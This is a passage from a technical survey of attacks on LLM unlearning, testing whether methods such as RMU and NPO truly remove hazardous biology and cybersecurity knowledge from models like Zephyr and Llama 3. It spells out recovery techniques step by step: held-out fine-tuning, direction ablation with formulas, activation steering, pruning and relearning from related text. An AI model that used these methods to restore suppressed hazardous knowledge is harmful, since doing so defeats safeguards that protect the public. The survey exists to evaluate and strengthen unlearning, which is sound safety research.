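Fine-tuning on the forget set is the strongest attack on unlearning, but it is also the hardest to interpret because the forget set contains the answers. To address this, Deeb and Roger unlearn a set of unrelated facts, let an attacker fine-tune the model on some of them (the set *T*), and then test it on the rest (the set *V*). Because the facts are unrelated, training on *T* cannot teach the model the facts in *V*. If accuracy on *V* rises, those facts must have been in the weights already.

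The attack works because unlearning treated *T* and *V* alike. If unlearning only gave the model a general tendency not to answer, training on *T* reverses that tendency, and the answers to *V* return too. If unlearning removed the facts, training on *T* restores only the answers to *T*.

As a formal standard, an unlearning procedure *U* should make the following quantity as small as possible:

max over attacks of the average, over random splits, of Acc_V( Attack_T( U_{T∪V}(θ) ) )

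Here θ is the original weights, *U* unlearns both *T* and *V*, and Acc_V is accuracy on *V*. The attack has access to the edited weights and *T*. Deeb and Roger study only one attack, retraining on *T*, so their results are a lower limit on what an attacker could recover.

The facts must be independent, meaning that nobody could work out one from the others. Deeb and Roger used four datasets.

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it | Why *T* should not reveal *V* |
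|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining | One event's exact year says little about another's |
| MMLU | General-knowledge questions in ten broad categories | Pretraining | *T* and *V* come from different categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 biology and cybersecurity questions | Pretraining | Similar questions filtered out |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Fine-tuning | The years are random |

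The full WMDP benchmark was unsuitable because some of its questions rely on the same facts or test the same skill. Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of its 3,260 questions. They say most of the dropped questions were fine, but that leaving in even a few overlapping pairs would have done more harm than using a smaller test. In each experiment, they retrained on four groups of 157 questions and tested on the fifth group.

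They unlearned the facts as plain sentences written by GPT-4o, but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. This guards against a method that only suppresses answers in one format. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods:

- RMU.
- Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.
- Random incorrect answer, which trains the model on sentences that state wrong answers.

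They adjusted the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

RMU and gradient difference both lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts clearly, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. After retraining on *T*, accuracy on *V* returned close to its original level for all three methods and all three pretrained datasets. Deeb and Roger summarise this with a ratio:

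recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model on *V* after retraining / accuracy of the original model on *V* after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88%. Retraining the original model as well is a sensible precaution, since practice with the question format could raise any model's score. But the recovery rate makes recovery look larger than the recovered share defined above does. If the original model scores 60%, a model that has lost all the knowledge and scores 25% by guessing still has a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean a score of 52.8%, which is 79% of the distance from guessing to the original score and still represents most of the knowledge.

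To check whether the retain loss had kept unlearning too weak, Deeb and Roger applied RMU to the Years dataset with increasing strength, until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%. Retraining still recovered most of the forgotten dates. The attack also recovered most of the lost accuracy in Li and colleagues' published RMU version of Zephyr.

They also needed to know whether the attack finds knowledge that is certainly present. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning never changed the first half, so it still held the facts. The retain set consisted of other random birthdays, so unlearning had to hide particular people's birthdays rather than the whole subject. This was difficult, but one version scored 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining quickly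 raised the score on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. The attack can therefore uncover individually hidden facts, at least when the hiding takes place in later layers.

Deeb and Roger did not test NPO. The most similar method they tested is gradient difference, since NPO is a damped form of gradient ascent. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) provides more direct evidence from a similar experiment on Llama 3.2 3B that included both NPO and RMU. The unlearned models answered none of the forget-set questions correctly. After they were retrained on part of that set, their accuracy on the rest exceeded 60% in the worst case.

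A high score on *V* is strong evidence that knowledge remained, but a low score is weaker evidence that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method might hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that uncovering *T* would not help uncover *V*. The design also suits facts better than skills, because a skill such as writing code is hard to divide into parts that do not help with one another. Much of what makes a model hazardous may be such skills.

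### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

The result differed on the fourth dataset, Random Birthdays, where the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Guessing alone would give a rate of about 26% if the original model answered nearly every question correctly, so those two methods may have removed most of the information.

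In an earlier version of the experiment, retraining did recover the facts, but that dataset listed some names more than once with different birthdays. A reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to find the duplicates, and correcting them reversed the result.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse. Their experiment cannot settle this, because the birthdays were both random and learned by fine-tuning, unlike the other facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle images as well as text. It compares real faces with synthetic identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. The model had learned the invented items by fine-tuning, and during unlearning this knowledge collapsed much faster than the pretrained knowledge. This comparison also varies both factors at once, but it makes the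 birthday result less likely to be a peculiarity of one dataset.

NPO's best results come from TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors whom the model knows only through fine-tuning. Knowledge of hazardous biology comes from pretraining, where a fact may appear in many documents and be connected to many other facts. A method that passes on TOFU may have solved only the easier problem of removing fine-tuned knowledge, which affects how much weight to give the evidence for NPO.

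### A model that never learned the facts

A model with no knowledge of a subject will eventually learn it if trained on the right text. An unlearned model's recovery after fine-tuning is therefore informative only in comparison with a control model that never learned the subject.

One control is to check that the training data does not give away the test answers. Deeb and Roger took a model that had never seen the random birthdays and retrained it on *T*. Its highest score on *V* was 31.2%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but picking the best of many runs on a small test tends to inflate the score. The birthdays in *T* therefore seem to be independent of those in *V*. They could not run this check on the pretrained datasets because Llama 3 already knew those facts, so the claim of independence there depends on the choice of questions.

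Feng and colleagues show why the check is necessary. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it cannot have learned anything about these authors. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, its accuracy on the remaining ones rose significantly. The questions must contain patterns that help a model choose the right option without knowing anything about the author. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a tester could easily have mistaken the improvement for evidence of hidden knowledge.

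The other use is to compare how fast models learn the material. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia. They trained one on all the articles and then applied RMU to remove biology. They trained another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. They then fine-tuned both on an equal mixture of biology and other text, until each predicted biology text as well as the untreated model did. The RMU model needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology, while the model trained without those articles needed 350 steps, or 92 million.

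Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original training data, or about 137 million tokens. The model that started without biology had to train on two thirds of that amount to catch up, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth, so it evidently already had most of what it needed. However, the models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment measured how well they predict text, not whether they can answer hazardous questions.

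A model may also recover slowly because it is damaged and learns everything more slowly. Shilov and colleagues checked for this with another of their methods, which left the model somewhat worse at general text. They compared that model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that both were equally good at general text when the fine-tuning began. Anyone who finds that an NPO model relearns slowly should make a similar comparison, because NPO lowers MMLU scores.

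The same comparison is possible on TOFU, where retraining takes little compute. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tunes several unlearned models on the forget set and tracks how fast they recover the answers. NPO models recover rapidly. The paper's proposed method resists better, but still falls short of a model retrained without the data. So NPO does not match the retrained model even on the kind of fact that seems easiest to unlearn.

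### Same answers, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) examined whether a tester could skip the fine-tuning and just compare the unlearned model's outputs with the control's. Their experiment used conditions unavailable to any real unlearning method. They trained one model of 100 million weights on English and Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to reproduce the control's output probabilities on both languages until the difference was close to zero, which made the unlearning almost perfect as judged by outputs.

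They then trained both models on Korean, and the formerly bilingual model relearned it much faster than the control learned it. They also trained a third model, with random initial weights, to imitate the control in the same way, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. All three models gave nearly the same outputs before the Korean training, so the difference in speed must come from what was left in the bilingual model's weights. The pattern was the same when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract, and it held at every learning rate they tried.

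Comparing outputs is even less reliable if the tester uses only wordings that appeared in the unlearning data. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught invented facts to small models from five families and trained a matched control for each on the same data without the facts to be forgotten. Many unlearned models looked close to the control on the original wordings. On paraphrases, their loss on the forgotten facts was 2.82 nats lower than if they had never learned them, which means a probability about 17 times as high. NPO was among the methods that tended to suppress only the wordings in their training data.

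Models retrained on identical data differ by chance. In Yang and Yeung's experiment, scores for individual facts commonly shifted by up to 0.93 nats from one retraining to another, so smaller differences between an unlearned model and its control mean little. When they set fixed pass marks for forgetting and for general damage, the control, which never saw the data, met all of them in only one of 45 cases. A test that fails such a model is measuring something other than residual knowledge. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) therefore first runs its test on an exactly retrained model, and judges unlearned models only if that model passes.

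No retrained model is available for Zephyr and hazardous biology. As a partial substitute, Yang and Yeung propose comparing the forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never learned. In their experiments, this test rejected the untreated model in all 45 cases and accepted the control in 44. Matching facts are easy to produce when all of them are invented, but it is much harder to find real virology that a model was never trained on and that is as difficult to guess as the virology it has unlearned.

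## Reading and editing the model's activations

Reading or editing an unlearned model's activations doesn't change its weights, so any knowledge recovered this way was still in them. When Zephyr is tested on biology questions, reading the activations recovers little of the performance lost to RMU or NPO. Editing them recovers all of the performance lost to RMU and about half of that lost to NPO.

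### The logit lens

A model that gives a wrong answer may still work out the right one in its middle layers and lose it before the end. The logit lens tests for this by applying the model's last step early:

1. Run the model on a question and take the residual-stream vector at the last token, after some layer *l*.
2. Rescale the vector as the model rescales its final one.
3. Multiply it by *W*, the matrix that turns the final vector into logits.
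4. Take whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest logit as that layer's answer.

Repeating this after every layer gives 32 accuracy scores for Zephyr. In the original model, Łucki and colleagues could read correct answers from layer 19 onwards, and the best layer scored 66.2%, slightly above the model's ordinary 64.4%. They could read much less from the altered versions.

| Model | Ordinary answers | Best layer | Recovered share |
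|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 31.8% | 6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 38.6% | 26% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 48.2% | 56% |

RMU's gain of 1.9 points is within sampling error, and picking the best of 32 layers inflates it. NPO's gain depends on the prompt format. With the chat template, the best layer scored 34.7%, compared with an ordinary score of 32.5%, a recovered share of only 7%. DPO's gain persists in both formats, so refusal training seems to leave many answers readable in the network's middle layers.

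Li and colleagues had also used linear probes on RMU models and found no trace of the unlearned knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* applies output, logit and probe tests to eight unlearning methods on three model families, and counts RMU among the robust methods.

### Why a failed reading does not prove erasure

The logit lens finds little in the original Zephyr before layer 19, although the model can answer most of the questions. One limit of the lens is that *W* decodes an answer only once the model has put it into the form that the output step uses. The same information may be present earlier in another form. A trained probe is more flexible because it learns its own way of decoding, but it shares a second limit with the lens.

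Both tools show only what the model computed on that run. RMU disturbs the activations at layer 7, so the 24 layers above it receive distorted input. If those layers never retrieve the fact, there is no intermediate answer to read, even if their weights contain it. Cutting off access to the fact would therefore be expected to produce a near-chance reading. Łucki and colleagues' other results show that RMU had merely cut off access, because the RMU model that scored 31.8% under the lens scored 64.7% once they edited its activations.

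### Removing a direction

Arditi and Chughtai (2024) carried out the first attack of this kind on RMU in only a few days and described it in an informal note posted that July, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. They ran hazardous prompts through the original Zephyr and its RMU version and compared the activations at the last token. The activations began to differ sharply at the output of layer 7, where those of the RMU model also suddenly increased in norm. Arditi and Chughtai concluded that RMU works mostly by adding a large fixed vector, which they call junk, to the residual stream whenever the text is hazardous. If so, removing the vector should restore the model.

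They borrowed the method, direction ablation, from research on refusals, in which Arditi and other colleagues had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Let **m**₀ be the original model's average activation on a set of hazardous prompts, and **m** the unlearned model's average on the same prompts. The direction is their difference, scaled to length 1:

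**r** = (**m** − **m**₀) / ‖**m** − **m**₀‖

While the unlearned model runs, the attacker replaces each activation **h** with

**h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**r**) **r**

The dot product **h**·**r** measures how far **h** extends along **r**, and the formula subtracts that component. An attacker can get the same effect permanently by editing the weights so that no layer can add a component along **r**.

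Suppose the activations had only two entries, with **m**₀ = (1, 2) and **m** = (7, 10). The difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so **r** = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a token whose activation was (2, 1) in the original model and is (8, 9) in the unlearned one. Then

**h**·**r** = 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.8 = 12

**h**′ = (8, 9) − 12 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

Applying the same formula to the original activation (2, 1) gives **h**·**r** = 2 and the same result, (0.8, −0.6). Ablation has therefore removed the added vector completely, and the attacker didn't need to know its length. It has also removed the original activation's component along **r**. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so removing one should do little damage unless the model uses that direction for something.

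Arditi and Chughtai extracted one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, and removed both at every layer. This made the RMU model coherent again, but its answers were not always correct. The original model answered one biology question with a specific fact, while the RMU model produced mostly line breaks. With the directions removed, the RMU model produced a fluent sentence stating that no such fact was known.

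On WMDP, the ablation recovered about 71% of the lost score in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Arditi and Chughtai interpreted the rest as a deeper kind of unlearning, in which knowledge stays inaccessible even after the junk is removed. They suspected that this happens because RMU's training code changes the directions that MLP neurons write but not the inputs that activate them. A neuron that once helped answer hazardous questions might now write junk in place of its old contribution. Their preliminary check was inconclusive.

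### One direction for each layer

Łucki and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of the 32 layers, and most of the supposedly deeper unlearning disappeared.

| Model | Biology before | Biology after ablation | Recovered share | MMLU before | MMLU after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 101% | 57.1% | 57.3% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 45% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 50.7% | 62% | 49.7% | 46.7% |

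RMU's biology score recovered fully, with no damage to general knowledge. Its cybersecurity score rose from 27.7% to 41.6%, a recovered share of 93%. For questions of this kind, the apparent deeper unlearning that Arditi and Chughtai described was mostly due to a weakness in their attack.

The attack recovered less hazardous knowledge from the NPO model than from the DPO model, which is some evidence that NPO does more than refusal training. (An appendix to the same paper gives 56.1% for DPO under what appears to be the same attack, which would make the gap larger.) But the attack also lowered the NPO model's MMLU score by 6.5 points. Losing general knowledge also makes a model worse at biology questions, so 45.1% probably understates how much hazardous knowledge the weights still hold.

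### Attacks without the original model

An attacker who has the original model has little need to attack the unlearned one, so Łucki and colleagues tested what an attacker could do without it. They computed both averages from the unlearned model's activations, one on hazardous questions and the other on harmless text (either Wikipedia articles or MMLU questions). They discarded outlying tokens because Zephyr's activations for the start-of-text marker and the first line breaks lie far from all the others and would have distorted the averages.

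| Model and test | Contrast with original model | Contrast with Wikipedia text | Contrast with MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biology | 64.9% | 52.5% | 54.6% |
| RMU, MMLU | 56.8% | 52.4% | 53.7% |
| NPO, biology | 45.7% | 49.4% | 42.2% |
| NPO, MMLU | 45.8% | 45.4% | 42.4% |

Against RMU, this ablation recovers about 67% to 70% of the lost score and lowers the MMLU score by three to five points. The attack is probably less precise because any model's activations differ between biology questions and Wikipedia articles. The averages therefore mix the shift that RMU added with ordinary differences of subject and format, and ablation removes some of both. The shift is still easy to find. When Łucki and colleagues plotted the RMU model's activations along the two directions in which they varied most, a straight line almost separated the hazardous tokens from the harmless ones.

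For NPO, the Wikipedia contrast worked better than the contrast with the original model, with a recovered share of 57%. The 45% in the main comparison therefore understates what direction ablation can recover from the NPO model. The result also suggests that the average difference between the two models does not capture NPO's effect very well.

They also tried choosing the direction using the first principal component, the direction along which a set of activations varies most. For NPO and DPO, this produced no significant gain in biology and lowered the MMLU score by about ten points.

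### Where the shift sits

For RMU, ablating the directions at only the three edited layers (5, 6 and 7) recovered all the lost knowledge. Ablating only the direction at layer 7 recovered 78% of it, for a score of 56.7%. The better result from three layers suggests that the disturbance builds up over the edited layers and is easier to remove as it forms.

Łucki and colleagues also ablated the NPO and DPO models at single layers, trying the first, the last and three in between. The best result was about 38%, at layer 15. For NPO, that is a recovered share of roughly a quarter, compared with 45% when they ablated at every layer.

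In the NPO model trained to forget cybersecurity, ablation at every layer reduced the MMLU score from 55.2% to 25.6%, which is no better than guessing, and the cybersecurity score from 32.7% to 23.4%. Removing a single direction at layer 15 raised the cybersecurity score to 35.0% and kept MMLU at 55.4%, but this recovered only about a quarter of the small amount of cybersecurity accuracy lost to unlearning. With the chat template, the reported scores after ablation did not collapse and were 34.1% on cybersecurity and 55.0% on MMLU.

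### Why a shared shift is easier to subtract

At a given layer, write the change that unlearning makes to the activation for prompt *x* as

**s**(*x*) = **m** + **δ**(*x*)

where **m** is now the average change over all hazardous prompts and **δ**(*x*) is what is particular to this one. Direction ablation removes everything along **m** and leaves the rest of **δ**(*x*) in place. It works well if **m** accounts for most of the harm.

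RMU's forget loss makes this likely because it uses the same target vector for every token of every hazardous text. RMU also edits only layers 5 to 7, so once the attacker removes the shift at layer 7, there is no later edited layer to reintroduce it.

NPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of particular answers. Lowering them can require a different change to the activations for each question, and the gradient reaches the weights of every layer. Averaging these changes over many questions captures only what they have in common. Removing that shared part at layer 15 does not undo the effects of edits to later layers. Because nothing in the loss makes the shared direction random, it may well be one that the model uses for other purposes, which would explain why ablation lowers the NPO model's MMLU score so much.

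In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues tracked how unlearning moved the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B along each principal component. Most of the movement was along the leading few, the pattern was similar for several unlearning losses, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of it. Relearning uses fine-tuning, which can reverse movement along several directions at once, each by a different amount. Removing one direction per layer is less flexible, so it can fail even when the change is mostly along a few directions.

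LUNAR, a method related to RMU, makes an even more concentrated edit. It retrains one MLP matrix so that activations on forget-set prompts move to a region where the model answers that it does not know. Its developers reported that it resisted the logit lens. *Red Teaming LLM Unlearning* describes an attack on a Llama-2-7B model that LUNAR had edited to forget synthetic legal contracts. The difference between the old and new matrices was close to rank 1, so the edit changed the layer's output along essentially one direction. Removing that direction raised first-attempt accuracy from about 5% to 100%.

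The attack also partly worked without the original weights. The attacker compared the model's average activations on prompts it refused with those on prompts it answered, and the edited layer stood out from the other 31. The direction found there nearly matched the true one (cosine similarity 0.988), and partly removing it brought accuracy to 45%. Invented contracts are a much narrower topic than hazardous biology, but the result fits the account of RMU as a shift along one direction, which is easy to locate and remove even when nothing about the answer can be read from the activations beforehand.

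### If RMU's forget loss reached zero

RMU's forget loss would fall to zero only if every hazardous token had exactly the activation *c*·**u** at layer 7. A model that has learned merely to add junk cannot get there. Let **h**₀ be the activation the original model would have produced, and split it into a part along **u** and a part **h**⊥ at right angles to it. If the unlearned model adds a multiple *a* of **u**, its loss on that token is

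‖**h**₀ + *a***u** − *c***u**‖² = (**h**₀·**u** + *a* − *c*)² + ‖**h**⊥‖²

The right choice of *a* makes the first term zero but doesn't change the second. To lower the loss further, the model must cancel **h**⊥, which contains nearly all the information specific to the question.

If the loss were zero, **h**⊥ would also be zero. Removing the direction **u** at layer 7 would then leave a vector of zeros for every token. The ablation would recover nothing, because later layers could not distinguish one question from another.

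In Zephyr's RMU version, ablating at layer 7 alone recovered 78% of the lost biology score, so the activations there still carried most of what the upper layers needed. The cosine similarities that Łucki and colleagues measured are consistent with this. If two activations of equal length share one component and otherwise have nothing in common, a similarity of 0.8 means that the shared component makes up 80% of each one's squared length, and the other 20% is what differs between tokens. The later layers rescale their input before using it, so a long shared vector shrinks this remainder, and removing the vector restores it to a usable size.

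Training the loss all the way to zero would defeat this attack but would not erase the knowledge, because the loss constrains only the output of layer 7, and only on hazardous text. The layers above would keep their original weights, including any biological knowledge stored there, and the layers below the edited ones would still represent the question. An attacker could try to pass that representation around the three edited layers, or retrain those layers.

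### Replications on other models

The attack on RMU also works on a larger and more capable model, though less completely. A later replication used Arditi and Chughtai's method to find the direction to ablate in versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 73.2% on biology before unlearning.

| Model | Biology before | Best score after ablation | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
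| ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
| IDK-AP, which trains "I don't know" answers | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |

Removing random directions or similarly built control directions produced no significant recovery, and MMLU scores stayed flat. Two other versions, one trained with gradient difference and the other with a variant of NPO, showed no confirmed recovery.

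Here the attack recovered slightly more from the NPO model than from the RMU model, the reverse of the result on Zephyr, which is a reason for caution about calling NPO more robust in general. However, this NPO model wrote incoherent text for every prompt, so its 56.4% shows that the correct letter became more probable and perhaps little else.

The RMU results have a milder version of the same problem. When the ablated models explained their changed answers, 40% of the explanations for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU supported the correct choice. The samples were small. The rate was also only 60 to 63% for answers that had been right all along, so some of the poor reasoning predates the attack. Even so, the recovered share of 57% on multiple-choice questions overstates how much a user would get from this model in conversation.

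The replication also tested whether unlearned models are just refusing to answer. Only the ILU-RMU model had a refusal direction clean enough to test. Removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero, but the biology score did not rise. In that model, refusal and unlearning work separately, so a jailbreak that only switches off refusals would not restore the knowledge.

### Steering

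An attacker can also use activation steering, which means adding a vector that pushes the model towards the lost answer or subtracting one that represents unlearning itself. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) subtracts a vector derived from authors in the retain set, so the vector doesn't contain the forgotten facts. Doing this across several consecutive layers recovered forgotten information about other authors, and a vector derived from Chinese questions worked about as well as one from English. The result held across models and unlearning methods. This suggests that these methods partly share RMU's weakness, since part of the change they make is common to all the forgotten facts. The scores are a worst case, because an attacker would have to find the best strength for the vector to match them.

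Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, tested steering on models unlearned with NPO, RMU and other methods. The targets were Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. For each question, they took the activation near the end of the network and subtracted the average activation for copies of the question that used invented names instead of the real ones. They added the resulting vector as the model began its answer. They then sampled 500 short answers with steering and 500 without, and counted how often words from the correct answer appeared. They summarised the comparison as a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means steering made no difference.

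The original models scored between 0.42 and 0.50. NPO models scored between 0.67 and 0.93, and RMU models between 0.63 and 0.90. So steering brought out correct words in the unlearned models but not in the original models.

Most of the models had not clearly unlearned anything, so this is not strong evidence that their knowledge was suppressed. Peleg and colleagues counted unlearning as successful if a model's answers overlapped little with the correct ones and it still did well on the retain set. Only two of nine NPO models and five of eight RMU models passed. In all seven, the overlap was about the same as in the original model, which often already met the overlap threshold. The experiment shows that the knowledge was accessible, but it provides little evidence about whether NPO or RMU can remove knowledge when they work as intended.

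Models unlearned by gradient ascent scored exactly 0.5 in eight of nine cases because they produced none of the correct words with or without steering, so these scores are not evidence of successful erasure. Peleg and colleagues also propose a test that requires no attack. If a model contains knowledge of a subject, replacing the real names in questions with invented ones should shift its activations in a similar direction from one question to the next. Otherwise, the directions should vary. This test distinguished Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models they tried. In the Llama-3-8B model trained by gradient ascent to forget Harry Potter, the shifts were about as consistent as in the original model, although the unlearned model's answers had no overlap with the correct ones.

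## Fine-tuning and pruning the weights

Editing activations recovered about half of the biology score that Zephyr lost to NPO. Fine-tuning recovered all of it, even when the training text was harmless and unlikely to have supplied the answers.

### Why a few training steps can be enough

A model that was never trained on a subject must store thousands of separate facts to do well on it. If the facts are still in the weights after unlearning, one change may make them all usable again.

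RMU is the simplest case. Suppose its edit only adds a vector to the activations on hazardous text, so that at layer 7

**h** = **h**₀ + *s* · *g* · **u**

where **h**₀ is the original activation, **u** is the fixed direction and *s* is the length of the added vector. The trigger *g* is close to 1 after a hazardous word and close to 0 in ordinary text. Let *L* be the model's prediction loss on the text an attacker uses for fine-tuning. By the chain rule, one token contributes

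∂*L*/∂*s* = *g* · (∂*L*/∂**h** · **u**)

to the gradient for *s*. The added vector spoils the model's predictions wherever it appears, so most tokens with *g* above 0 favour a smaller *s*. Their contributions add up, and a few steps can shrink *s* considerably. This helps with every hazardous question, including those on topics that the training text never mentions. If *g* is 0 for every token of that text, the gradient for *s* is also 0, and training leaves the added vector in place.

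The single number *s* is a simplification, because RMU changes many weights in three layers. But it suggests that fine-tuning on a text can undo RMU only if the text triggers the disturbance at least weakly. Harmless biology text can trigger it, as the RMU model's gibberish about bacteria showed.

NPO has no such trigger, but Łucki and colleagues' examples all taught the model to avoid the correct letter in multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on a few harmless questions with the correct letter filled in could reverse much of this avoidance.

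### Ten harmless examples

Łucki and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune each altered version of Zephyr on 5 to 1,000 examples. The table shows biology scores for two of the smallest runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Five forget-set examples | Recovered share | Ten retain-set examples | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 94% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 51% | 52.7% | 66% |
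| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 81% | 57.0% | 80% |

The ten retain-set examples came from general biology, and training on them lowered MMLU scores by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models recovered completely.

Fine-tuning on ten examples raises the RMU model's score by 31.7 points, or about 400 of the benchmark's 1,273 questions. To teach the model those answers, each short passage would have had to cover about 40 questions on topics that the retain set is supposed to exclude. The answers are far more likely to have been in the weights already.

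The case for hidden knowledge is a little weaker for NPO. Its ten examples were multiple-choice questions, so the model also got practice with the test format. Łucki and colleagues did not fine-tune the original Zephyr on the same questions, which would have shown how much practice alone raises the score. A few questions might teach or restore a habit such as picking the longest answer, which O'Brien and colleagues found scores 46% on its own. NPO's 47.4% is barely above that, and its 52.7% only moderately. The complete recovery after 1,000 examples is much harder to explain without hidden knowledge.

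The summary table in the paper by Łucki and colleagues lists only the runs with five forget-set examples, which makes NPO look more resistant to fine-tuning than it is. In those runs, about half of the accuracy that NPO removed stays lost. That share falls to a third with five more examples from a set further removed from the hazardous topics, and to zero with 1,000. NPO therefore makes the attacker use more data, but still only a small amount. On cybersecurity, even the five-example run recovered 74% of the accuracy NPO had removed, compared with 94% for RMU.

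*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also finds that NPO is harder to reverse than RMU when the attacker has little data. It fine-tunes unlearned models on a tenth of the forget set, then measures the shortest prefix of a forgotten answer that makes the model produce the rest. Extraction was hardest from the NPO models. In *De-attribute to Forget*, by contrast, NPO models recovered the forgotten answers rapidly, but that attacker had the whole forget set.

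RMU resists fine-tuning poorly even when the attacker trains on facts unrelated to those in the test. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, using Deeb and Roger's held-out design, reports that accuracy on cybersecurity facts the attacker had not used rose from 28.7% to 54.6% after fine-tuning.

### Deleting the weights that suppress

Pruning sets chosen weights to zero, which can hardly teach the model anything.

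Łucki and colleagues used set-difference pruning, a technique that three of them had earlier helped to develop for locating the weights responsible for a model's safety training. It gives each weight *w* a score,

importance = |*w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*|

which estimates how much the loss *L* would change if *w* became zero. The attacker computes this score once on hazardous text and once on general-knowledge questions. They then delete the weights that rank near the top for hazardous text but not for general knowledge.

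In an ordinary model, this procedure should remove hazardous knowledge, because the weights that matter most for hazardous text include those that store it. In an unlearned model, the weights that suppress this knowledge also matter a lot for hazardous text and very little for other text. Łucki and colleagues describe the selected neurons in one place as storing hazardous knowledge and in another as inhibiting it. Only the second description fits their results, because the biology scores rose.

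| Model | Share of weights deleted | Biology before | Biology after | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.9% | 29.9% | 54.0% | 70% |
| NPO | 2.0% | 29.5% | 40.4% | 31% |
| DPO | 2.4% | 27.9% | 50.4% | 62% |

MMLU fell by 0.6 points for RMU and 2.1 for NPO, so the deleted weights did little else in either model.

Pruning recovered half as much from the NPO model as from the refusal-trained model, which is one of the better results for NPO. But NPO adjusts weights that already had a use, and setting one of them to zero removes its original value along with the adjustment. Fine-tuning can move the weight back towards its old value, which may be why it recovered so much more.

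On cybersecurity, pruning recovered 95% of what RMU had removed but almost nothing from NPO or from DPO, the refusal-trained baseline. Because pruning also failed against DPO, its failure against NPO is not evidence that NPO erased the knowledge.

### Relearning from loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested an attacker who can use public text but lacks the original model and the full forget set. They chose 15 WMDP questions and looked up public articles on their subjects. A GPT model then wrote paragraphs of general background, and a check removed any that contained an answer. After fine-tuning unlearned models on these paragraphs, they asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10.

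| Model | Original | After NPO | After relearning | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 5.92 | 1.29 | 4.97 | 79% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.69 | 1.38 | 3.47 | 90% |

NPO was the most robust of the five unlearning methods tested on Zephyr. Scores for the other four returned to between 5.87 and 6.2, close to or above the original score.

Hu and colleagues also argue that unlearning with LoRA is easier to reverse than unlearning that changes all the weights, but their scores don't really support this. After relearning, the version of Zephyr unlearned with gradient ascent scored 5.2 when the unlearning used LoRA and 6.2 when it changed all the weights. For NPO, the scores were 5.08 and 4.97.

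A more serious weakness is that the ratings measure how relevant an answer is to the question. The unlearned models often wrote broken text, so a model that regained only its fluency would also score higher.

Their experiment on copyrighted text avoids this problem. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B until it had memorised an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then used NPO to unlearn the excerpt. They tried to recover it by training the model on generic facts about three of the characters, which GPT had written and which contained none of the novel's text. They then gave the model the first half of 15 passages of 80 words each and compared its continuations with the real ones. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, the model scored 0.84 before unlearning, 0.03 after unlearning, and 0.72 after relearning. The facts could not have taught the model the novel's exact wording, so that wording must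 still have been in the weights. However, the model had learned the excerpt through fine-tuning, whereas models learn hazardous biology during pretraining.

They also used TOFU's fictitious authors to test directly whether the training text could supply the answers. The attacker trained each model on questions that mentioned one book by each author, then asked for the titles of the others. A Phi-1.5 model that had never seen the authors named none of those titles after this training. A version that had learned the authors and then unlearned them by gradient ascent succeeded in up to 40% of cases.

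#### How one word brings back another

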